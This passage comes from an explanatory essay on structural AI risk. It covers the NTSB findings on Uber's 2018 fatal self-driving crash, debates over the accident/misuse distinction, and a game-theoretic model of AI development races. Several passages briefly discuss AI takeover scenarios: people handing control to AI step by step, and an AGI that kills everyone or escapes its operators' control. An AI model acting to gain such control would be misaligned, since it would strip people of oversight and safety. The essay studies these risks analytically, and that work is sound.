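| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
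| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software registers an emergency |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds and software plans a gentle slowdown |

Because the software kept starting over, it treated Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, as a series of new objects. It also had no provision for people who cross away from a crosswalk. It could have worked out from her movement that she was crossing only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. Uber knew that people crossed roads this way. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and the company trained them with motorised dummies. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

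When the software registered the emergency, it did not brake, because Uber had built in a one-second delay, called action suppression, for whenever the car needed to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared or change its braking very abruptly. During that second the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, and the operator was supposed to take over, although no alarm told her that the delay had begun. Uber said it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have softened the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

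The car also had Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which were off whenever Uber's computer was driving. Volvo and Uber gave investigators two technical reasons. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake unit had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its own system switched on. In 17 of them the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors. However, when Thatcham Research in Britain restaged the crash on a closed course, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. An engineer quoted in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck,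 Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop* more cautiously estimated that braking in the last 1.3 seconds would have cut the speed from 43 to 24 mph, which would have improved her chance of surviving.

Uber later changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should take priority. In December 2018 it resumed testing with both systems active. So the conflict between the two systems was a real but solvable engineering problem, and Uber had begun testing on public roads without solving it.

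### The operator and the company

With both sets of brakes restricted, the operator was the last safeguard. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

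The investigators described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to watch a machine less closely the more reliably it works. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to the driver, which it said let it run more test cars, and supplied a tablet to make logging easier. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phone use. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

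According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019), the Board voted 3–0 that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and blamed all three on an "inadequate safety culture". The other contributing causes were Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

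The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first. The NTSB traced that chain back into the company, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend, but still named the last failure in it as the probable cause. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote separately that the crash was "not an accident", because everything about it was predictable except the exact time and place.

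### Which causes would the 2016 list catch?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* defines an accident, at its broadest, as harm from poor design, which covers the discarded tracking history and the missing provision for jaywalkers. These were faults in ordinary software rules as much as in a learned model, but the paper also counts harm from implementation errors. Its concern about systems that give no warning in unfamiliar conditions applies too. The software repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg, a strong sign that something was wrong, but the operator heard no alarm until a fifth of a second before impact.

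Better software alone might have saved Herzberg. Uber reran the crash in simulation with a version of its software from September 2018, which classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to prevent the collision. This is good evidence that the crash involved a technical failure of the kind the 2016 researchers wanted to prevent, although Uber had an interest in showing that it had fixed the problem, and by then its engineers knew exactly which case the software had to handle.

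The braking delay is harder to classify, since it worked as Uber intended. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre could be reasonable in an experimental system, where false alarms are common. Braking hard for no reason might also cause a rear-end collision. Of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber recorded between September 2016 and March 2018, 25 were rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit Uber's car, though the NTSB does not connect them with false braking. The NTSB objected to Uber's decision to reduce the car's braking while relying on a single, inadequately supervised operator.

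This supervision arrangement resembles the 2016 paper's drone example, in which the drone may explore only while a trusted controller can still rescue it. At Uber, the person in that role was watching television. The paper does not explain how to keep a bored person alert, or what to do when a company removes the second person who might have noticed the lapse.

That decision, the unwatched footage and the missing safety manager are organisational failures, and none of the five problems covers them. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* reported that Sumwalt called both the software's and the operator's behaviour "symptoms of a deeper problem". There was also an internal warning, which Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, dated to a few days before the crash. According to Sherman (2018),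 in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*, a leaked email from the manager, Robbie Miller, told senior executives that the cars were having frequent accidents. The NTSB's figures complicate that warning, since other vehicles had struck Uber's cars in 33 of the 37 recorded incidents. But the email suggests that managers received a safety concern while there was still time to act.

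### The evidence for competitive pressure

The final report confirms the essay's claims that the sensors detected Herzberg early and that Uber had deliberately restricted emergency braking. The essay contrasts brittle vision with disabled brakes, but the investigators found both problems. The software never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian, so the commentators whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe set aside were partly right.

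It also shows that the car had two emergency braking systems. Volvo's was off because of the radar and brake conflicts, and Uber had limited its own because of false alarms. Fortune mixed up the two in its coverage of the preliminary report, writing that Uber had disabled Volvo's system to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior".

The essay's claims about motive still rest on press reports. Business Insider reported that, according to insiders, the car's creators had prevented it from braking hard in an emergency, even for "a squishy thing" (Uber's term for a person or an animal). Slashdot's *At an All-Hands Meeting, Uber CEO Said The Company Deserves Some Fault* summarises the same investigation as finding that engineers faced pressure to tune the car for a smoother ride before a big year-end demonstration. *Chaos at Uber May Have Caused Fatal Autonomous Car Accident* (2018), a weaker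 source from the law firm Kelley Uustal, adds that some executives feared the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would drop the project. A later Business Insider report, based on interviews with ten current and former employees, described a unit where people believed promotions were political.

Khosrowshahi told employees "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *We have screwed up*. He was admitting that the company was partly at fault, but this does not explain why its engineers made particular choices.

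The official explanation and the press explanation are compatible, because false alarms make a car jerk, which can both endanger the traffic behind it and make a bad impression on the chief executive. The NTSB took Uber's reasons largely from Uber, which would prefer a technical explanation to admitting that it was trying to impress its chief executive. Business Insider relied on insiders, who may have had grievances. The NTSB's final report doesn't link any design decision to rival companies or to anyone's career, but the Board was investigating the causes of a crash, not Uber's strategy.

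There is better evidence of pressure to move quickly. According to the NTSB, Uber said that using one operator per car allowed it to increase the number of test cars. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reports that the change doubled the miles a pair of drivers could log, and that a safety driver emailed the head of the unit with concerns. Uber also wanted to offer driverless rides to the public by the end of 2018, according to internal notes described in The Verge's *Uber suffered from self-driving car problems before Sunday’s fatal crash*.

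Haste does not have to come from competition, though. Landsberg's simpler explanation for the removal of the second operator was that the tests were going well and Uber had become complacent too. If the unit feared closure because its market prospects were poor, as the essay says, it was competing most immediately for a place in Uber's budget. Rivals may have made those prospects worse, but nobody has documented that they did.

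The crash also does poorly on the essay's counterfactual test. An attentive operator could probably have prevented this death, and so could Uber if it had resolved the conflict with Volvo's brakes before it started testing. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two people per car, which suggests that the market did not force every developer to use only one, as Uber did. But the article appeared after the crash, so it does not establish what Cruise was doing beforehand.

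The risk that some crash like this would happen was more structural. Arizona had almost no requirements for companies that tested with a person in the car, and when the NTSB finished its report, other developers could still test there as Uber had. Federal safety reports were voluntary, and only 16 developers had submitted one, while California alone had given permits to 62. Five of the Board's six recommendations went to regulators or to the association that represents state motor vehicle officials, and one went to Uber. These recommendations support the essay's argument that better engineering needs help from regulation, though the Board made them without finding that competition had caused the crash.

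### Testing the 2016 list against real failures

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, also use the Uber crash to criticise the 2016 paper. Writing as researchers at the AI Now Institute at New York University, they matched three of the paper's five problems to real cases and looked for what each problem's description left out. They argue that the 2016 paper's list puts too much weight on what the designer controls and too little on how organisations and users behave. Competition between developers is not their main concern.

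Under safe exploration, Raji and Dobbe pair the Uber crash with an earlier one. On 7 May 2016, the month before the 2016 paper came out, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a truck near Williston, Florida, and its driver died. The system did not distinguish the truck's white side from the sky, so it neither warned the driver nor slowed down. The driver could have overridden it at any time, but he had come to rely on it too much, and its steering-wheel check on his attention did not keep him engaged. Raji and Dobbe conclude that both cars had a working safety feature, human intervention, that the people involved did not use. They argue that the developers should have expected the technical errors, because both companies were in effect testing unfinished products on the public.

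This is a useful point, and the NTSB's findings about complacency support it. But the crashes only loosely match the problem of safe exploration, since neither car was deliberately experimenting with its driving when it crashed. Distributional shift, which Raji and Dobbe do not examine, would fit the Tesla's trouble with a white truck against the sky at least as well. They also say that the NTSB declared Uber's safety culture the official cause of the Uber crash, but the Board treated it as the source of the contributing factors.

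For negative side effects, Raji and Dobbe discuss the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's recommendations that led to a lawsuit over the exposure of customers' private records. They doubt Netflix would have compromised as willingly without the legal threat, because the data improved its product so much. They contrast this with screen addiction, where companies face less legal risk and have changed little. The Netflix example comes closer than Uber to showing the effect of a deployment incentive, because the company can gain from the harm, but Raji and Dobbe give no evidence about Netflix's internal decisions. They also include harms that occur before a system is in use, such as poor pay for the workers who label data and the climate effects of computing.

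Raji and Dobbe's example of scalable oversight is IBM's Watson at the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The hospital spent $62 million over five years on a tool to advise on cancer treatment. Privacy law prevented the tool from using patient records, so it relied on medical guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help. It also adapted poorly to new evidence. Raji and Dobbe describe a cancer drug that was approved based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions.

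They write that the programme closed as a result, before any doctor trusted the tool with real patients. The dates conflict, because they place the drug's discovery in 2018 but cite a 2017 article for the closure. The example still illustrates the danger of training on a substitute for the real thing, which the 2016 paper had already described. It shows a costly product that doctors would not use, but no injured patient.

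Raji and Dobbe draw three themes from these cases:

- Researchers should study mistakes in building and maintaining systems as well as flaws in their theoretical design.
- They should test their ideas about safety against real cases.
- They should consider everyone a system affects, and give those people a meaningful way to object.

Raji and Dobbe describe their workshop paper as an initial investigation. They chose cases to fit three headings, so their study cannot show how often the 2016 vocabulary is inadequate. Their conclusion that the reported causes are "hardly ever" technical malfunctions is too strong for a handful of chosen cases. For the Uber crash, the NTSB documented software faults in detail alongside the company's failures, and Uber's own simulation suggests that fixing the software would have been enough to prevent the crash.

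## Is structural risk a third category or a way of looking at every risk?

Writers have read the 2019 essay in two ways. Some treat structural risk as a third kind of risk, alongside accidents and misuse. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists the three together and cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe for the third. *What we're missing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes upheaval that advanced AI would probably bring even if developers designed it safely and people used it responsibly. Google DeepMind also defines structural risk as a separate category, which excludes any harm that one person could have prevented. Other writers treat structure as a set of questions about incentives that an analyst can ask about any risk, including accidents and misuse.

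The essay's wording supports both readings. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that AI's effects on nuclear deterrence do not fit neatly into the two existing categories, which suggests a third. But they call their proposal a "structural perspective" and apply it to risks that look at first like ordinary accidents or misuse. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) combines both ideas in one passage, where it presents its subject as a structural risk and recommends a structural perspective on the grounds that risks depend on one another.

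The choice affects what counts as evidence, because people can count the members of a category, and a perspective has no members.

### Clarke and Whittlestone's reading

Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone wrote their 2022 post partly because they were confused about which risks counted as structural, especially when a familiar accident had a structural cause, such as a developer's incentive to skimp on safety. They decided that structure is primarily a perspective. They took many of their points from a talk by Zwetsloot, who co-wrote the essay, so this is probably close to what he, at least, meant.

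Taking the structural perspective on a risk means examining how incentives make people, even competent and well-meaning ones, more likely to do something harmful. Anyone can do this for any risk, so people who hold this view reject questions about what share of existential risk is structural and how much priority work on "structural risk" deserves. They suggest asking how important structural causes are for one particular risk, and how much changing incentives would reduce that risk compared with other measures.

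They still found it useful to list some risks that arise mostly from structural causes, and they kept the essay's two directions of influence.

| Example | Direction of influence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The Uber crash | Incentives shape AI | Accident |
| Researchers publish language models for the sake of reputation, and others use them for mass misinformation | Incentives shape AI | Misuse |
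| Competent people hand control to AI step by step because they must stay competitive | Incentives shape AI | Neither |
| Cheap misinformation makes it harder to respond together to a global crisis | AI shapes incentives | Misuse |
| AI speeds up risky science, and the results reach people who want to do damage | AI shapes incentives | Misuse |
| States can find and sabotage one another's nuclear forces | AI shapes incentives | Neither |
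| Surveillance pays better, and privacy erodes | AI shapes incentives | Neither |
| Large companies gain more from size, and markets become monopolies | AI shapes incentives | Neither |

Four of the eight examples do not overlap with the old categories. They are the best argument for a third category, although they come from people who warned against one.

The handover example is weaker than the other three. Clarke and Whittlestone put it outside the accident category because nobody in the story is incompetent. But they had defined accident risks, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe did, as risks from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. If AI systems gradually gain control over the future without anyone intending it, that is an accident by that definition, however competent the people were. Whether a case falls outside the old categories depends on whether "accident" refers to the machine's behaviour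 or to human fault, and the argument that followed was largely about this.

### Krueger's objection

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, wants to drop the division between accidents and misuse. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* he predicts that companies will deploy AI negligently and ignore the costs to everyone else, which he considers normal for any such technology without regulation. Calling the result an accident excuses developers who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did know. Calling it misuse suggests that a villain planned it. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but Krueger thinks most people are selfish enough to accept some risk to humanity for a large personal benefit.

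Krueger recommends Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a primer, but they reject claims like his that most existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". His claim withstands their objection if he means that bad incentives play a part in most of the ways AI could kill everyone. He points out that even the disaster stories of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for warning about uncontrollable machines, include races and teams that convince themselves to neglect safety precautions.

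Most of the replies concerned the word "accident". John Wentworth said it makes him think of a painfully obvious risk that nobody mitigated, which is how he understood industrial accidents to work. Rohin Shah gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents while still blaming Boeing. He thought "structural" was the word that excuses people, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. He agreed with Krueger about situations that do not involve releasing a product.

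Usage of the word "accident" is split outside AI. Another commenter, Olivier Coutu, said that road-safety specialists are giving it up because it implies that nobody is to blame, and the NTSB's vice chairman refused to call the Uber crash an accident for much the same reason. Steven Byrnes replied that the presidential commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had the word in its title but still assigned plenty of blame.

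Krueger told Shah that he had made a good point, but still worried that people who blame developers will think they only need to be more careful, and will miss the incentives that push them towards less care. His position is awkward because he wants to hold developers responsible and also to explain their conduct by the pressure they are under, which can serve as their excuse. A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post, apparently Krueger, wrote that Uber's engineers had put looking good ahead of safety, and had perhaps told themselves that they had no choice because their livelihoods were at risk, "which perhaps they were".

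Byrnes defended the distinction because he needs to tell people that he is worried about an AGI that kills everyone even though the people who switched it on did not want that. He said newcomers keep assuming he means someone who uses AI to kill on purpose, even after he has corrected them 25 times. Rob Bensinger drew the same line between outcomes that developers intended and outcomes that they did not. He would count it as an accident if a would-be dictator lost control of his own AI, because the dictator's wishes would make no difference to what happens. But he complained that the word "accident" sounds minor, as if someone had broken a plate. He also opposed the alternative "recklessness", because researchers who do not feel reckless would conclude that the warning was meant for others.

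Krueger answered that a known side effect is not an accident, and he thought "unintentional" would usually be the better word. He conceded that the distinction was probably a useful simplification in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", where he took it to show that AI can get out of control and that misuse is not the only danger. He did not think it helps anyone understand the risks in more depth. So he accepted it for roughly the purpose Byrnes had in mind, explaining the subject to people who have only thought about villains.

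Byrnes, for his part, conceded that accident and misuse are a poor dichotomy for AGI risk. He imagined a war in which both sides use AGI and humanity dies in the crossfire. The AGIs do what their generals want, so this is not an accident in his sense, and he would not necessarily call either side's conduct misuse. He and Krueger still disagreed about how clear the line is between intended and unintended behaviour. Byrnes thought the unclear cases were exceptions he could usually set aside, while Krueger thought that intentions are always incomplete and that the line blurs on close inspection.

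### A scale borrowed from criminal law

In a comment on Clarke and Whittlestone's post, Krueger suggested replacing the two categories with a scale of fault. He credited an earlier version to Henry Ashton, probably Hal Ashton of University College London, who studies how the law might judge an algorithm's intentions. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) explains most of the steps on the scale in more detail.

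| Step | Krueger's gloss | Legal meaning or example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Roughly misuse | The person aims at the harm, even with a small chance of success, like an assassin who shoots from very far away |
| Oblique intent | A known side effect | The person aims at something else but is practically certain of the harm, like someone who bombs an aircraft for the insurance money |
| Recklessness | A known chance of a side effect | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk |
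| Negligence | A chance the person should have known about | The person is unaware of the risk but falls short of a reasonable standard |
| Accident | Nobody could have expected the person to know | No fault |

The Model Penal Code, which many American states have adopted at least in part, has four levels of culpability, from purpose down to negligence. Krueger's lowest level is narrower than any category in the 2016 paper. Amodei and colleagues would call harm from a designer's carelessness with the learning process an accident, whereas Krueger would call it negligence.

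On this scale, Uber's decision to make its test car wait one second before braking hard involved neither kind of intent, because nobody at Uber wanted to hit a pedestrian and a death on any one trip was far from certain. It was not an accident in Krueger's sense either, because Uber added the delay on purpose and anyone could foresee that a car that brakes late will sometimes hit something.

The decision was reckless as Krueger explains the term, since Uber knew there was a chance of harm. The Model Penal Code also requires the risk to be unjustifiable, and the NTSB faulted the delay only in combination with a single, badly supervised operator. A manager who knew that operators were using their phones and relied on one anyway looks reckless, while an engineer who set the delay assuming that someone alert was at the wheel looks negligent at most.

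The reason for the delay also matters, because preventing violent braking in traffic justifies more risk than pleasing a new chief executive does. Anyone judging how much a person is at fault therefore has to find out what competitive and career pressure that person was under.

The scale works less well for products that are used many times. Ashton notes that with automation, a tiny chance of a bad outcome can add up to a high one. If a car has a one in 100,000 chance of killing someone on each trip, the chance of at least one death is about 39% over 50,000 trips and above 99.9% over a million. A company that knows this becomes practically certain of a death as its cars make more trips. Someone applying the scale literally would move the company from recklessness to oblique intent, though each trip is as safe as before.

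The scale also doesn't explain why a person took the risk. A lazy company and a company that feared a rival can rank the same on it, but a government would need different measures to change their behavior. And if AI gives large companies an advantage and a market becomes a monopoly as a result, there may be no guilty state of mind to grade.

### What safety engineers mean by an accident

Wentworth and Shah appealed to the way industry talks about accidents. The best-known theory of accidents comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote about Three Mile Island that "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019). In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow sorts technologies by whether their parts interact in complex or in simple, linear ways, and by coupling, meaning how quickly and directly trouble in one part spreads to the next. In a system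 that is both complex and tightly coupled, several small failures can combine in ways that operators do not understand until it is too late. Extra precautions can make matters worse by adding complexity. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

Perrow includes the organisation in his explanation of an accident. In a passage from the 1999 edition that a CAIDA slide reproduces, he also writes that the warning signs come from technological and economic systems, which elites built and which people can change or abandon. This is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call a structural perspective, and Perrow reached it without needing a separate category alongside "accident".

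According to *High reliability organizations*, the systems engineer Nancy Leveson studies the same features of complex systems as Perrow but is more hopeful than he is. Quoting from memory in a comment on Krueger's post, Erich Grunewald said she defines an accident as roughly an unplanned and undesired loss. Under a definition like this, the loss makes an event an accident, whether its causes lie in a sensor, a manager or a regulator.

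This only partly supports the people who defended "accident" against Krueger. Engineers do use the word for events that have organisational causes and involve plenty of blame. But Amodei and colleagues define accidents by a list of errors in building a machine learning system, so their sense is much narrower than Perrow's. Anyone who cites industrial usage is defending a broader idea than the one in the 2016 paper.

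Perrow also limited where his theory applied. After the financial crisis of 2008, some scholars applied it to the banks, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *Innovating Our Way to a Meltdown* advised readers to see the crisis as a systems accident. Perrow disagreed. In his chapter *The meltdown was not an accident* (2010), he accepts that finance was complex and tightly coupled, but blames key people who knew how much danger they were creating for their firms, their clients and society. So he, like Krueger, would not call a disaster an accident if the people who caused it knew the risk. Unlike Krueger, he also criticised structural explanations. In *Markets, Information, and the Spreading of Risks*, Perrow (2010) called structure and culture "valuable but incomplete" and argued that social scientists had greatly neglected the role of individuals.

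### Kilian's classes

Kyle Kilian, of the Transformative Futures Institute, has tried to turn structural risk into something that researchers can classify and track. He first posted his paper in June 2024 and revised it in May 2025. Kilian begins with Clarke and Whittlestone's two groups, renames them and adds a third:

- Antecedent structural causes are conditions that come before an AI hazard. For example, a company in a race releases a misaligned model before anyone has tested it thoroughly.
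- Antecedent AI system causes run in the other direction, as when AI makes it easier to design a biological weapon or when social media algorithms help to polarise voters.
- Deleterious feedback loops are cycles in which each side's response strengthens the other's. Kilian's example starts with China's policy of merging civilian and military research, which increased American distrust and contributed to limits on chip exports. The limits then encouraged a black market and sped up China's own chip-making.

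The feedback class is useful because a one-way list misses that, in a race, each competitor's haste is both a result and a cause. But the classes overlap. Kilian writes that all structural risks involve feedback loops, and he admits to a chicken-and-egg problem in deciding which cause came first. The biological weapon is also clearly a case of misuse. Kilian introduces structural risks as a distinct category and later says that they are clearer as a perspective, so his paper contains both readings too.

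Kilian names trust, power and incentives as the three drivers of structural risks and traces them from individuals up to the whole world. He proposes an index with four dimensions: how fast AI spreads, how far companies and armed forces build it into their work, whether policy is improving, and how much people and organisations depend on it. Analysts would put each measure on a common scale, such as 1 to 100, and combine them into a total for a country or the world. Kilian compares the index to those that governments and companies use to judge political stability, and he also wants to feed its values into simulations.

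Kilian acknowledges that the measures would need proxies and expert judgement, and that they would not quantify any particular risk. Adoption is a weak proxy for danger, because a hospital would raise the figures for spread and dependence whether it installed a well-tested diagnostic tool or a bad one. The total also depends on how much weight analysts give each dimension, and Kilian offers no test of whether countries with higher scores suffer more harm.

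### What each reading lets a researcher measure

Researchers who treat structural risk as a category can collect cases, count them and report a share, but they need a rule for deciding which cases belong. One rule would admit only harms that involve neither a malfunction nor malice. This is fairly clear, but it excludes the Uber crash, the essay's main example of incentives causing harm. Another rule would sort cases by whether they were caused mostly by incompetence (accidents), malice (misuse) or incentives (structural risk). Clarke considered this in a later reply to a comment and found it unclear what "mostly" would mean. He had come to think the abstraction largely unnecessary, because failures often combine all three causes.

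An invented example shows why dividing risk into shares by cause doesn't work. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new system has a dangerous fault, and a 50% chance that its developer, under pressure from a rival, releases it despite the fault. The chance of harm is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. If the pressure disappears and the chance of release falls to 10%, the chance of harm falls to 2%. It also falls to 2% if the pressure stays but better engineering cuts the chance of a fault to 4%. Each change alone eliminates 80% of the risk. The two shares add up to 160% because the harm requires both a fault and a release, so making either much less likely prevents most of it.

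Both 80% figures are meaningful, and each shows how much a given change would reduce a given risk, which is the question Clarke and Whittlestone recommend asking. A researcher can also compare the cost of the two changes, or calculate that together they would bring the chance down to 0.4%, but cannot say that the risk is 80% structural and 20% everything else.

The structural perspective has its own weakness, because researchers who use it will always find a possible structural cause. Every developer has some incentive to release a product, so finding one in the history of a failure proves very little. A researcher also has to show that the developer would have acted differently without that incentive, and the evidence on Uber is not enough to show that.

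The same standard applies to Krueger's claim about extinction. To support it, he would need to estimate how far the risk would fall if developers faced better incentives but the technical problems stayed as hard as they are now. He gives no such estimate, and Kilian's index could not supply one, because it would track the pressures but not the effect of removing them.

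## How can competition lead careful developers to take risks?

Nobody can observe how Uber would have run its test programme without rivals, but a researcher can use a mathematical model of a race to change one incentive while holding everything else constant. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built such a model for *Racing to the Precipice* at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Dafoe later worked. *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016, the year *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared, and papers on AI races still cite it.

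### The rules of the race

Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, meaning its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's system works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

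A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, which is how much it minds a rival winning. At an enmity of 0 it is equally happy whoever succeeds, and at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

### Two teams and a small lead

Suppose there are two teams, both know both capabilities, and one leads by 0.2. The trailing team can win only if its safety level is more than 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the trailing team can win with a level just under *s* − 0.2, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s* × (1 − enmity). Undercutting pays when

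*s* − 0.2 > *s* × (1 − enmity), which simplifies to *s* > 0.2 / enmity.

The leader therefore stops at a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, or at total safety if that ratio is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Disaster risk | Payoffs (leader, trailing team) | Payoffs if both agreed on total safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.8, 0.6 | 1, 0.75 |
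| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.4, 0.2 | 1, 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.2, 0 | 1, 0 |

Both teams in this model know exactly how dangerous each safety level is. Neither makes a mistake or prefers a disaster to a rival's success. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader still accepts a 60% chance of disaster because if it were any more careful, the other team would take more risk and overtake it.

In the first two rows, both teams would gain from an agreement on total safety. In the last row, the trailing team has no reason to sign because it gets nothing either way. It expects to lose a safe race, and it hates its rival too much to benefit from the rival's win.

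In this model, however, one team can sometimes greatly reduce the risk on its own. Suppose the lead is only 0.1 and the enmity is 0.5. In the race, the leader's safety falls to 0.2, the disaster risk is 80%, and the leader's expected payoff is 0.2. If the leader instead bound itself irrevocably to total safety, the trailing team would win with a safety level just under 0.9. The risk would fall to about 10% and the leader's expected payoff would rise to about 0.45, so it would be better off losing. The commitment has to be binding, because once the rival had settled on that level, the leader would be tempted to trim its own safety slightly and win. Since one team can reduce the risk this much if its rival believes the commitment, the risk does not clearly pass Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual test.

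### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues compare three settings. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, as in the example above, every team knows all the teams' capabilities. The model draws each team's capability at random from a range. The wider the range, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. The figures below come from their formulas, with capabilities between 0 and 1.

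| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Its own capability | 55.6% | 72.2% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Every team's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% | 66.7% | 83.3% |

In the model, development is always safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team has a reason to take risks if it learns that it is weak, or that it leads but a rival is close behind. When enmity is low, full information can be safer than private information, because a leader that knows it is well ahead has room to be careful. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might sometimes keep their knowledge secret, but they admit that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

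Extra teams raise the risk in every row of this table. When every team knows every team's capability, this happens only because the top two teams tend to be closer together in a larger field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. In the full-information model, most of them would add no danger unless they were close behind the leader. Extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. If capabilities range from 0 to 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

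Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn reached a similar result about the number of competitors in a 2026 working paper. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, each firm in their model spends a larger share of its resources on speed as more firms enter. Firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good, since a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. The researchers also find that a firm that credibly commits to going slower can slow its rivals and leave everyone better off. Limits on computing power can backfire when there are few firms, because a firm with more resources may spend some of them on safety.

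### Why real companies might behave this way

The model assumes that safety slows teams down and that teams care about coming first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, examines when companies are really in that position.

Askell and colleagues begin with the ordinary reasons why a company makes safe products. Customers avoid dangerous ones or pay less for them, victims sue, regulators impose fines, and a bad reputation costs sales. They expect all of these incentives to be weaker for AI. A customer cannot easily judge how safe a neural network is, and its developer may not know either. The harm often falls on people who never bought the product, such as defendants whom a court assesses with biased software. And a company can pay damages only up to what it owns, so it has little financial reason to distinguish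 between an accident that would bankrupt it and one a thousand times worse.

Competition lowers investment in safety further, even where these incentives exist. If one company saves time by testing less, the others expect to fall behind, so they cut their own testing to catch up. Askell and colleagues write that, at worst, this continues until winning is barely worth anything to the winner.

They ask why the same thing doesn't happen everywhere, since drug companies also gain by reaching the market early. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers together make it unprofitable for any drug company to fall below a minimum level of safety. The harm from a race would then depend on the sector's minimum as well as on how intense the competition is.

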